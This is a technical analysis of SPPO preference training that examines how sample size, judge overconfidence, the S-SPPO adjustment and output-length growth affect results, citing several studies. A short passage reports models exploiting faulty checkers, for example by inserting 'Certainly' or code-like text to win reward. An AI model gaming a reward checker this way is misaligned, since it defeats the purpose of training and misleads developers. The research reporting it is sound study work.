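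Each response gets only a few draws, so training relies on patterns that different responses share. Suppose, for example, that 400 responses in a round all answer the question directly, and each has a true win probability of 0.7. If all of them enter the loss and their errors are independent, the typical error in their average target is about 9 at K = 5, where the expected average is 160. At K = 2 the error is about 11 and the expected average is 100. Both errors are small enough for the model to learn that direct answers tend to win. Matching the signal-to-noise ratio at K = 5 would take four times as many responses at K = 2, because each response is compared with one other response instead of four. With about 20,000 prompts in a round, common patterns can have enough responses for this, but rare ones might not.

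Working with the logarithm of the update helps errors in the estimates average out across prompts. They would not average out if developers used each estimate to calculate the factor e^(ηP) and trained on that. Suppose η is 10, the true value of P is 0.7, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The estimate is correct on average, but the factor is e² times too small half the time and e² times too large the other half, so it is 3.8 times too large on average, however many prompts are used.

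Random errors also have limited scope to build up between rounds, unlike errors that go in the same direction every time. Noise in the first round produces a slightly different model, but the second round measures new responses against that model, so it introduces new errors.

### Where the averaging argument weakens

The pull towards 1/2 does not have mean zero, but for a fixed response it is less harmful than it looks, because it multiplies every average target by the same factor, (K − 1)/K. At K = 2 the factor is 1/2, which is equivalent to lowering η from 1,000 to 500. At K = 5 it is 4/5, which is equivalent to lowering η to 800.

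Selection causes a less regular distortion, because SPPO uses the same scores to choose the pair and to set the targets. At K = 2 both responses always enter the loss, but at K = 5 a response enters only if it has the highest or lowest score, so whether it is included depends partly on the error in its score.

Suppose the responses have a strict ranking and the judge always follows it. A response with true win probability p is the best of five with probability p⁴ and the worst with probability (1 − p)⁴. The average targets at η = 1,000 are then as follows.

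| True win probability | Exact win probability's target | K = 2, average target | K = 5, chance of entering the loss | K = 5, average target if it enters | K = 5, average counting omitted responses as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 16% | 268 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 100 | 25% | 374 | 93 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 | 66% | 400 | 262 |

At K = 5, a response that is slightly better than average gets a target more than twice as large as it should when it enters the loss. Responses with win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 get almost the same target and differ mainly in how often they enter the loss. But every average target has the right sign, so selection changes how strongly training favours a good response without reversing the preference. If omitted responses count as zero, the averages at K = 5 are close to those at K = 2, though the strongest responses gain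 more.

The result is worse for prompts whose responses are all equally good. If the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the top-ranked of five responses has an average target of about +260, when it should be 0. These errors have no consistent direction and can cancel across prompts, but they add noise to every batch. *S-SPPO* (2026) addresses a related weakness. It describes the distance between SPPO's estimate and 1/2 as uncalibrated and adjusts it according to how similar the winner and loser are in meaning.

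Repeated passes over the same data also weaken the argument. The second pass uses the same responses and targets, so it repeats the errors of the first instead of averaging them with new ones. Once a network with billions of parameters has learned the shared patterns, it can start to fit the errors in individual targets. Wu and colleagues set their learning-rate schedule for 18 epochs per round but carried the model from the first epoch into the next round, which limits the problem for them. Developers who train for longer on fixed estimates are more exposed to it. Sampling and judging new responses for each pass would restore the averaging but require more compute.

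### What the convergence theorem covers

verl describes SPPO as theoretically guaranteed to let the language model converge to the von Neumann winner. The theorem that Wu and colleagues prove is narrower. It assumes exact win probabilities and assumes that training carries out the multiplicative-weights update perfectly in each round. It then concerns the average policy over T rounds, which picks one of the T policies at random and answers with that one. With η proportional to 1/√T, the gap between this average policy and the equilibrium shrinks on the order of 1/√T. The gap is the win probability of the best possible opponent against the average policy, minus the average policy's win probability against that opponent.

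The standard proof for this kind of update is short and shows why the step size must be small. Choose any response y* as the opponent and add up the logarithmic form of the update over all T rounds. The total rise in the log-probability of y* can't exceed −log π_1(y*), the distance from its starting value to certainty. Because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Combining these facts and dividing by ηT gives

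P(y* ≻ average policy) − 1/2 ≤ −log π_1(y*)/(ηT) + η/8

The first term falls as η grows, and the second rises. As T grows, choosing η proportional to 1/√T makes both terms shrink at the same rate. The bound on log Z_t also implies that replacing log Z_t with η/2 introduces an error of at most η²/8, which is negligible when η is small but not when η is 1,000.

For a response with a starting log-probability of −200, the theorem guarantees a win rate of no more than 60 per cent against the average policy only after 10,000 rounds with η = 0.4. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds with η = 1,000, which makes the right side of the inequality about 125. The left side cannot exceed 1/2, so the bound gives no information about that experiment. The theorem also does not account for estimates from five samples, the constant η/2 or training on only two responses per prompt.

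Developers normally deploy the last model rather than one chosen at random from all the rounds, and with circular preferences the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example, the policy starts by giving A half the time and B and C a quarter each. With the exact update at η = 1,000, it almost always answers C after one round, because C did best against A. After the second round it almost always answers B, which beats C, and it still does after the third. That policy loses to A two times out of three, even though every win probability was exact. Real training moves only a small part of the way towards such large targets, so its effective step is much smaller than η suggests. Smaller steps would make these changes less abrupt, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the last model at any step size.

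## The experiment with two and five samples

The convergence theorem doesn't show how noisy estimates affect a real training run, which only an experiment can establish. Wu and colleagues trained the same model twice, estimating win probabilities from two responses in one run (K = 2) and from five in the other (K = 5). They concluded that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates, and also observed that answer length grew less with K = 2. The two runs finished with almost the same length-controlled win rate, but their noise levels differed much less than one would expect from the sample sizes.

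### Set-up

Both runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. The prompts for the three rounds came from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and PairRM was the judge. Wu and colleagues took this set-up from the company Snorkel, which had trained the same model with three rounds of DPO and the same judge.

Both runs generated five responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst of them, which the researchers picked by average PairRM score difference from the group. K affected only the next step. At K = 5, the estimated win probability of the winner or loser was its usual average over all five responses. At K = 2, it was the average over the selected pair alone:

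estimate for the winner = (1/2 + P(winner ≻ loser)) / 2

The loser's estimate followed the same formula with the roles swapped.

Training was also gentle, because the researchers took the model for the next round at the end of the first epoch, when the learning rate was only a little over half the peak it was due to reach after 1.8 epochs. The experiment therefore can't show how much errors in individual targets would matter in longer training.

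### Results

After each round, Wu and colleagues tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Win rates are in per cent and lengths in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| K = 2, round 1 | 23.85 | 23.53 | 1,948 |
| K = 2, round 2 | 26.91 | 27.24 | 1,999 |
| K = 2, round 3 | 28.26 | 28.22 | 1,961 |
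| K = 5, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 |
| K = 5, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 |
| K = 5, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |

The paper also announces a run with K = 3, but even the version published at ICLR 2025 gives no results for it. With only two values of K, a trend is hard to tell from chance.

To support the claim that the method is robust to sample size, Wu and colleagues note that five samples (K = 5) did better than two in the first round and that the difference then diminished. This is true of the length-controlled win rate, on which K = 5 led by 0.94 points after the first round, trailed by 0.02 after the second and led by 0.27 after the third. On the raw win rate the difference grew, with K = 5 trailing by 0.02 points after the first round, then leading by 0.38 and finally by 2.80. After the third round the K = 5 answers were also 202 characters longer on average, and the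 benchmark's judge favours longer answers, so the length correction removes most of the 2.80-point lead.

The claim about length holds for the three rounds together. Average length rose by 285 characters (17 per cent) at K = 2 and by 487 (29 per cent) at K = 5. But after the first round, the K = 2 answers were longer by 93 characters. The K = 5 answers then grew by 164 characters in the second round and 144 in the third, while the K = 2 answers grew by 51 and then shrank by 38.

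The first round gives the cleanest comparison because both runs started from the same model. From the second round on, each run sampled from its own model, so any earlier difference, whether due to K or to chance, also affected the new training data. The later rounds are the ones that matter for iterative training, but one pair of runs isn't enough to distinguish a lasting effect of K from a chance difference in the first round.

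The starting model may matter as much as K. Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with K = 5, and its answers grew by 167 characters over three rounds, less than Mistral's did at K = 2. They report no K = 2 run for Llama.

### A pair chosen from five

The results of the K = 2 run are weak evidence that sampling two responses would be enough, because both runs in this experiment trained on the best and worst of five. A developer who samples only two responses has to train on the better and worse of those two, which gives a narrower contrast between winners and losers. If the responses have a strict ranking, the best of five has an average true win probability of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the best of two. The K = 2 run also needed five responses and ten comparisons per prompt, the same as the other run, so it saved no computation.

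The estimates also differed less in accuracy than their sample sizes suggest. Suppose the ranking is strict and the judge gives hard verdicts. The winner's estimate is then always 0.90 at K = 5 and 0.75 at K = 2, while its true win probability varies from prompt to prompt. In this case, switching from five samples to two raises the root-mean-square error only from 0.156 to 0.164, but it multiplies every target by 0.625.

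PairRM returns probabilities, so the opposite case, where the responses have similar scores, also matters. When the differences are small, a response's win probability rises almost in proportion to the gap between its score and the policy's average score. The developers don't know that average. The K = 5 estimate in effect approximates it with the mean of the five scores, and the K = 2 estimate uses the midpoint between the highest and the lowest.

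If the scores follow a normal distribution, the mean of five typically differs from the policy's average by 0.45 standard deviations, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest of the five differs by 0.51. The mean of two randomly chosen responses would differ by 0.71. Moving from all five samples to the highest and lowest therefore raised the error by about 14 per cent, while using two random responses would have raised it by 58 per cent. The increase was smaller because the highest and lowest scores contain much of the information in the full group.

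Changing K changed the size of the targets as well as the noise. With hard verdicts the targets are ±400 at K = 5 and ±250 at K = 2, but a less confident judge narrows the gap between the two settings. If the five responses have evenly spaced scores 0.5 apart, the winner's target is about 210 at K = 5 and 190 at K = 2. With scores 2 apart, the targets are about 372 and 250. The more confident PairRM was, the more the two settings differed in step size as well as sample size. If smaller steps helped, they could have hidden some harm from the extra noise at K = 2.

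### How much the targets matter

A separate experiment in the same paper gives some idea of whether step size could have had such an effect. Wu and colleagues reduced η from 1,000 to 100, which makes every target ten times smaller. The final length-controlled win rate was similar, but the model had moved much less from its starting point. They measured this movement on 1,000 test prompts by estimating the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the trained model and the starting model on the trained model's own responses.

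If a tenfold change in the targets made little difference to the win rate, the much smaller change between K = 5 and K = 2 probably didn't have a large effect that the experiment missed. This makes the similar win rates at K = 2 and K = 5 easier to trust but also less informative, because the win rate is unlikely to respond much to a change in the targets alone. It may depend mostly on which responses training pushes up and which it pushes down, and the selection step fixed that before K had any effect.

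However, reducing η shrinks all targets by the same factor, while noise makes some prompts count for more than they should and others for less. A method could therefore tolerate smaller targets and still suffer from noise. The paper also gives no output lengths for the run with η = 100, so we can't tell from this comparison whether smaller targets affect length.

The K = 2 results also show that averaging over five responses can't explain most of SPPO's lead over DPO and IPO in these experiments. Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO estimates win probabilities from more than two responses, whereas the DPO and IPO losses use a single pair. But SPPO at K = 2 also sets its targets from a single pair, and it still reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.26 per cent. The best rounds of their own DPO and IPO runs, with the same judge and selection method, reached 24.23 and 23.78 per cent.

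The size of that lead is less certain. Snorkel's DPO model scored 26.39, much closer to SPPO's score, and the paper's text gives IPO's best result as 25.45, higher than any IPO figure in its table.

### Sampling error on the benchmark

A different set of 805 instructions would give somewhat different win rates. If every verdict were a hard win or loss, a win rate of 30 per cent would have a standard error of

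√(0.3 × 0.7 / 805) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 points. Because the benchmark's judge returns probabilities, the standard error of the raw win rate is probably somewhat smaller. The length-controlled rate comes from a regression and has its own standard error, for which 1.6 points is only a rough guide.

The standard error of the difference between two models depends on how correlated their results are across instructions. It would be about 2.3 points with no correlation, 1.6 with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.0 with a correlation of 0.8. Some correlation is likely because the two runs started from the same model and trained on the same prompts.

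At any of these values, the final length-controlled gap of 0.27 points is well within sampling error. The raw gap of 2.80 points is 1.2 standard errors with no correlation, 1.7 with a correlation of 0.5 and more than 2 with a correlation of 0.8. It would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the correlation were above about 0.6. The researchers could check the correlation from the verdicts on individual instructions, which the paper doesn't include.

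The 0.27-point gap between the two settings has a standard error of 1.6, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the advantage of K = 5 runs from −2.9 to +3.4 points. The upper end is nearly as large as the 3.74 points that the K = 5 model gained in its second and third rounds combined. The result therefore doesn't show that the two settings perform equally well. It rules out a very large benefit from the extra comparisons, but the benefit could still be large enough to matter to a developer.

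The difference in length is less likely to come from the choice of instructions. If answer lengths had a standard deviation of 1,000 characters, which is only a guess, an average over 805 answers would have a standard error of about 35 characters, and the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of about 50. The final difference of 202 characters is about four times that standard error, and the 93-character difference in the opposite direction after the first round is nearly twice it.

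None of these calculations includes variation between training runs. Another run with the same settings would sample different responses and produce a somewhat different model, and the differences could grow over three rounds. Wu and colleagues report one result for each K in each round, with no repeated runs or error bars.

In their K = 5 run, the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round, then recovered to 7.49 and 7.59. They can't explain the drop, and without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether it was chance or an effect of the method. They report no MT-Bench scores for K = 2 and compare the two sample sizes only on AlpacaEval, so a loss of accuracy in mathematics or general knowledge at K = 2 could have gone unnoticed.

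### What a cleaner experiment would vary

A better experiment would use four comparisons to separate the effects of the number of responses generated, the number of opponents used in each estimate, and the size of the targets.

| Question | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does noise in the targets matter? | Add random errors of known size to the targets | Training pairs and average target |
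| Do more opponents help? | Judge the selected pair against 1, 4 or 19 fresh responses | Training pairs and average target |
| Does a wider choice of responses help? | Select the pair from two responses or from five | Number of fresh opponents and average target |
| Does step size matter? | Use several values of η | Training pairs and estimates |

Fresh opponents are responses that were not used to choose the pair, so using them also avoids selection bias. The researchers can keep the training pairs exactly the same only in the first round. After that the models differ and generate different responses, so the researchers would have to keep the selection procedure the same instead.

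Adding errors directly is the simplest test of robustness to noise. Researchers could increase the errors until performance fell, which would show how much noise the method tolerates. They could also repeat the test with a judge that returns a single hard verdict, which can vary, because results with PairRM's probabilities may not carry over to such a judge.

Such an experiment would need repeated runs and a larger test set. If runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per setting would still leave a standard error of 0.8 points on the difference. Reducing the error from the choice of instructions to 0.5 points would take about 8,400 instructions, assuming hard verdicts and a correlation of 0.5. That is roughly ten times as many as in AlpacaEval.

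Researchers could also compare the two final models' answers directly instead of comparing each with GPT-4 Turbo's. Wu and colleagues did this for their SPPO, DPO and IPO models, with PairRM as the judge, but did not include the K = 2 models. A different judge would be better, because PairRM also supplied the training signal.

### Later evidence

*S-SPPO* is indirectly relevant to the number of samples because its method also replaces an average over the group with a value from the selected pair. In the method's general form, the adjustment to a response's estimate depends on how similar the response is in meaning to all the other K − 1 responses. Computing all these similarities can take a lot of compute when K is large, so in practice the method uses only the similarity between the winner and the loser. The paper describes this as a Monte Carlo estimate of the group average, meaning an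 estimate from random samples. But the judge picked the winner and loser as the two extremes of the group, as in the K = 2 run, rather than at random, so their similarity may differ systematically from the average.

The same paper challenges the broader claim that SPPO is robust, reporting that training can become unstable when the judge confidently prefers one of two responses that mean nearly the same thing. Averaging over more opponents would not correct a judge that is overconfident about all of them.

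## When the judge is overconfident: errors that more samples do not remove

*S-SPPO* (Xiwen Chen et al., ICML 2026) attributes a "critical instability" in SPPO to the judge's overconfidence. PairRM often gives one of two responses a near-certain win when both mean almost the same thing, and the squared loss then trains the model toward large targets for negligible differences.

### Near-certain verdicts on near-identical responses

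The researchers measured similarity with an encoder, a small model that turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity S of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with negative values set to 0. For each pair of winner and loser, they compared S with how far the estimated win probability was from 1/2. They argue that a well-calibrated judge's estimates would approach 1/2 as S approaches 1. PairRM's estimates were often far from 1/2 even when S was above 0.9, and the pattern was the same with two other encoders.

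PairRM needs a score difference of only 4.6 to return a probability of 0.99. If it ranks five paraphrases with that much confidence, the best gets an estimate of about 0.9 and the worst about 0.1, so their targets at η = 1,000 are about +400 and −400. These are the same targets that a correct answer and a wrong one would get. Since the paraphrases don't differ in meaning, the model can only learn from their wording, layout or length. With twenty paraphrases, the targets would be about ±475, further from the correct value of 0.

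As training makes a model's responses more alike, a well-calibrated judge gives win probabilities closer to 1/2, so the targets shrink and training slows down. An overconfident judge also prevents this slowdown, because it keeps producing full-size targets however little the responses differ.

High similarity and a confident verdict don't prove that the judge is wrong, though. A win probability measures how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. If nine readers in ten slightly prefer the clearer of two paraphrases, 0.9 is correct. *S-SPPO* includes no human verdicts on these pairs to show whether the judge is wrong. Part of its evidence is that PairRM agrees with people 59 per cent of the time overall, which makes such frequent near-certainty hard to justify.

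### How S-SPPO changes the training

S-SPPO samples five responses and lets PairRM choose the best and worst, as SPPO does. It then computes the similarity of these two and moves both estimates towards 1/2:

new estimate = 1/2 + (1 − S)(estimate − 1/2)

Suppose the winner's estimate is 0.9 and the similarity is 0.8. The estimate is 0.4 above 1/2, and the formula keeps a fifth of that distance, which gives 0.58. The loser's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.42. The table shows the winner's new estimate and target at other similarities.

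| Similarity | New estimate | Target at η = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | +400 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | +200 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | +80 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | +20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

General-purpose encoders can miss small but decisive differences, such as a minus sign that makes a mathematical answer wrong. When that happens, S-SPPO learns too little from the pair, but the formula never reverses the judge's verdict. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, S-SPPO scored 44.2 per cent with Mistral and 78.9 with Llama, compared with 44.0 and 78.2 for SPPO. These gaps are too small to show an improvement, but they give no sign of harm. The formula also can't correct a verdict that favours the wrong response, and if the two responses differ in meaning, most of the error in the target remains.

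The second change addresses a possible side effect of the first. The researchers worry that if many targets are close to zero, the model could start to represent different responses almost identically inside the network. They therefore add a term to the loss:

λ × (cosine similarity of the model's final hidden states for the winner and loser)

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. Minimizing the term pushes the two vectors apart. The term acts on the model's own representations and does not use the external encoder.

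The paper sets λ to 1 and reports the best results for values between about 0.1 and 1. These values are hard to reconcile with the formula as printed. At the start of a round, a target of 80 contributes 6,400 to the loss and a target of 400 contributes 160,000, while the new term can't exceed 1. If λ has a noticeable effect at these values, the code probably scales the two terms differently.

*S-SPPO* also proves that the adjustment preserves the game behind SPPO. If the original probabilities for two responses add up to 1, so do the adjusted ones, because both move towards 1/2 by the same factor. But the proof adjusts each comparison by its own similarity, while the training procedure averages the comparisons first and then adjusts the average by the similarity of the winner and loser. These calculations generally give different answers, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the procedure.

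### How strong the evidence is

The researchers trained the same two models as Wu and colleagues, with K = 5 throughout. Each cell below gives the results after the first, second and third rounds. Arena-Hard scores are win rates on a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, and AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

| Model and benchmark | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |
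| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 31.73, 35.15, 38.77 | 31.33, 37.07, 40.95 |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 18.7, 20.4, 23.3 | 21.5, 21.8, 23.9 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 7.21, 7.49, 7.59 | 7.55, 7.55, 7.66 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 24.79, 26.89, 28.53 | 24.28, 28.22, 30.84 |

The case for instability rests on the first two rows. The fall from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard, which the paper calls a "severe performance collapse", could easily be chance, because a win rate of 30 per cent over 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, the score fell by 0.08 on a ten-point scale. That drop comes entirely from the second turn, where the score fell from 7.73 to 7.49, while the first-turn score rose slightly. Under SPPO, Mistral improved on both benchmarks after the first round, and both models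 improved on AlpacaEval in every round. Wu and colleagues claimed that SPPO's gains, unlike those of iterative DPO and IPO, were consistent across benchmarks. The Llama results cast some doubt on this claim, but they are weak evidence of instability.

There is better evidence that S-SPPO improves on SPPO, since S-SPPO leads in all six rows after the third round. But the SPPO figures come from Wu and colleagues' paper and released models, so differences in code or luck could account for part of the lead. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated SPPO in *RSPO*, which gives a rough idea of how much luck matters. They trained Mistral with SPPO's default settings and reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.17 after three rounds, 0.64 points above Wu and colleagues' 28.53. S-SPPO's lead on the same model is 2.31 points, more than three times that difference, though a single repeat is weak evidence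 of how much results usually vary.

*S-SPPO* also tests its two changes separately on Llama. These length-controlled win rates come from a newer configuration of AlpacaEval's judge, which gives higher scores than the one used for the table above.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, neither change | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Adjusted targets only | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
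| Hidden-state term only | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| Both | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

A win rate near 45 per cent has a standard error of up to 1.75 points on this benchmark, so the final gain of 0.41 points from the hidden-state term alone is indistinguishable from zero. Even the gain of 2.67 points from both changes is uncertain without the verdicts on individual instructions. Separate measurements also give little sign of the collapse that this term is meant to prevent. Tang and colleagues found that Self-BLEU, which measures how much responses to the same prompt overlap in wording, rose only from 0.751 to 0.758 over SPPO's three rounds. This evidence is indirect, because responses can differ in wording while their hidden states become more alike.

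If overconfident verdicts damaged SPPO a little more in every round, S-SPPO's lead over it should grow. In this table the lead barely grows, from 2.49 to 2.53 to 2.67 points, and with adjusted targets alone it shrinks from 2.70 to 1.37. Under the judge's older configuration, however, S-SPPO started 0.40 points behind on Llama and finished 2.18 ahead. Whether the damage appears to build up therefore depends on the judge's configuration, even though the models are the same.

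The adjusted targets are also smaller on average, which could help for reasons unrelated to similarity. In Wu and colleagues' test, making the targets a tenth of the size barely changed the final win rate, which makes this explanation less likely. A more direct test would multiply every target by the average of 1 − S and compare the result with S-SPPO.

### Why one kind of error cancels and the other can build up

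SPPO can tolerate few samples and still be vulnerable to a biased judge. Sampling error largely cancels across prompts, but judge error often depends on the response. If the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of response, those errors don't cancel, and the model learns the bias.

Suppose the judge adds 0.05 to the win probability of every response with bullet points. At η = 1,000 and K = 5, this raises their average target by 40. If the model trains on 400 such responses under the same assumptions as before, sampling error typically shifts the average by about 9. With 10,000 responses, the typical shift falls to about 2, but the bias is still 40. Raising K to 20 reduces the sampling error further but increases the bias to 47.5, because the self-comparison then pulls the estimate less strongly towards 1/2.

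Overconfidence about paraphrases doesn't fit neatly into either category. The conference summary of *S-SPPO* describes the judge's chosen winner as arbitrary. If it is, the errors point in different directions on different prompts and should mostly cancel, even though comparing each response with more opponents wouldn't remove them. They would do harm mainly by making the gradients noisier. Lasting damage requires the winners to have something in common, such as a more formal tone. *S-SPPO* suggests that both kinds of harm occur but doesn't test whether the winners of near-identical pairs share any features.

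The clearest tests of this distinction come from a related field, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or model checks whether each answer is correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to a perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

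Training suffered more when the checker accepted wrong answers in a predictable way. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began using the word and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, because a rare error becomes common once the model learns to trigger it.

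Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies in this field, finding that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. If a fifth of correct answers and a fifth of wrong ones get the wrong reward, the average difference in reward between them shrinks to 60 per cent of its true size. Likewise, if a random fifth of hard verdicts flip, a true win probability of 0.7 becomes 0.62, which is still above 1/2.

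In one study from their survey, researchers trained a model against a judge that scored each step of the model's reasoning. When they rephrased the model's responses, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared, so the judge's preferences for wording were consistent enough for training to exploit them.

Random errors still harm training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02 per cent on a mathematics benchmark with rewards flipped for 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.85 per cent without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped for 30 per cent. Real judges also rarely make purely random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that errors from model-based checkers depend on the order of the answers and the phrasing of the prompt, so they are neither uniform nor independent. Adding more judges may not help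 much either, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In another study from the survey, nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Random errors can also become systematic. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6 per cent of 300,000 preference labels, yet performance still followed the trend predicted by theory, though a little less closely. The researchers suspect that such noise needs more comparisons to average out. When it doesn't average out, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), a reward model can memorize some of the mistaken labels, and the policy trained against it then amplifies the errors. Sampling more responses from the policy can't remove these errors, because the judge now makes them consistently.

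### More rounds and other remedies

Three rounds may be too few to show the full effect of judge error. Tang and colleagues extended their SPPO run on Mistral to nine rounds, again with PairRM and K = 5. The model was best after the third round, and its length-controlled win rate then declined. They suspect over-optimization, meaning that the model kept improving according to PairRM after it had stopped improving by other measures. PairRM may be reasonably accurate on responses like those of the starting model, but less accurate as the policy moves away from them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker correctly rejected 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

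The decline could have causes other than judge error. The model could have overfitted to the prompts, because a nine-round run with three portions of prompts and one portion per round has to reuse them. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also argues that errors from noisy labels can accumulate in iterative DPO because each round's model becomes the reference for the next. This is mainly a danger when the same error recurs from round to round.

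Tang and colleagues address this problem by penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy closer to responses that PairRM can judge, though it doesn't make PairRM more accurate. With the best version of the penalty, Mistral's length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 35.44, compared with 29.17 for the best of the nine unpenalized rounds. That lead is much larger than S-SPPO's, although the researchers tuned the penalty but ran SPPO with its default settings. On Llama, SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter judge did about as well as the penalized method with PairRM, as one would expect if the penalty partly makes up for a weak judge.

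Developers can also correct the judge before training starts. *reWordBench* (2025) does this for reward models that score one response at a time, by paraphrasing each response in the training data and penalizing any difference between the scores of the original and the paraphrase. The resulting models were also more robust to kinds of rewording that weren't in their training data. The equivalent for PairRM would be to add pairs of paraphrases to its training data, with 1/2 as the correct probability. Unlike S-SPPO's adjustment, this could also change which response the judge picks.

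## Output length over successive rounds

If a judge consistently prefers longer answers, sampling more responses does not remove that preference, and output length should grow each round. Wu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with DPO, IPO and SPPO, using the same prompts and PairRM as the judge. *S-SPPO* repeats this set-up with its adjusted targets. All four methods made the answers longer, by very different amounts. SPPO with K = 2 finished with shorter answers than any of the four.

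### Growth under one judge

The starting model's answers average 1,676 characters on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table shows the average after each round, the total growth, and the total change in the length-controlled win rate in percentage points.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Growth | Change in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 | 513 | +5.19 |
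| IPO | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 | 1,084 | +2.95 |
| SPPO, K = 5 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 | 487 | +11.42 |
| S-SPPO | 2,039 | 2,206 | 2,326 | 650 | +13.73 |

IPO is the clearest case of length growing without a gain in quality. In its second round, its answers became 57 per cent longer and its raw win rate rose by 2.61 points, but its length-controlled win rate fell by 2.70. DPO's answers grew by another 161 characters in the third round while both win rates fell. SPPO and S-SPPO improved on both win rates in every round, so longer answers don't necessarily mean a model is getting worse.

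Length depends on more than the training method. Snorkel's DPO model and Wu and colleagues' DPO model had the same starting model and judge, but Snorkel's answers average 2,736 characters, 547 more than the other model's. Length can also grow without PairRM. *S-SPPO* also lists results for Self-Rewarding training, in which a 70-billion-parameter model judges its own responses. That model's answers grew from 1,092 characters after the first round to 2,552 after the third.

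*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) estimates how much of DPO's benefit comes from length. It tests models from the TÜLU 2 family on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, a variant that compares answers of similar length. DPO raised the win rates of the 7B, 13B and 70B models by 4.73, 6.47 and 8.33 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 3.20, 5.10 and 6.96 points on AdapAlpaca. Between a sixth and a third of the gain disappeared when the answers were of similar length.

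### How much length varies between runs

After three rounds, SPPO's answers were 202 characters shorter with K = 2 than with K = 5. Three sets of measurements for SPPO with K = 5 on Mistral give a rough idea of how often a gap this large would arise by chance.

| Measurements at K = 5 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Growth after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 | 308 |
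| Rerun by Tang and colleagues | 1,802 | 1,909 | 2,051 | 249 |
| Released models, measured in *S-SPPO* | 2,028 | 2,172 | 2,294 | 266 |

The last row needs some caution. *S-SPPO* reports lengths for new answers generated with the models that Wu and colleagues had released. The trained Mistral models' answers averaged 131 to 173 characters longer than the published figures, but the untrained model's average fell by 54 characters, from 1,676 to 1,622. Generation settings, such as the prompt format or the maximum length, probably account for some of these changes. A setting that lengthened every answer can't explain both Mistral results, though a single setting could affect the trained and untrained models differently. With Llama, the new averages were 48 to 76 characters higher for the starting model and all three trained models.

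The released models may also differ from those in the original experiment. Wu and colleagues retrained their model after its first release, using a slightly modified prompt, and described the new win rates as comparable. Their note appears in kaykyr's adapted copy of their code, *SPPO*. The note gives no response lengths, so the new prompt's effect on length is unknown.

These measurements also change the comparison between SPPO and S-SPPO. On Mistral, S-SPPO's answers look 163 to 187 characters longer in each round when compared with the published SPPO figures. The differences shrink to 11, 34 and 32 characters with the new measurements, which come from the same team, so the two methods produced answers of almost the same length. On Llama, S-SPPO's answers were still 159 characters longer after three rounds.

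The three third-round figures for K = 5 differ by up to 243 characters, more than the 202-character gap between K = 2 and K = 5. The K = 2 answers, at 1,961 characters, are shorter than all three. If K had no effect and the four figures came from comparable runs, the K = 2 figure would still be the lowest one time in four, so this result is weak evidence of a real difference.

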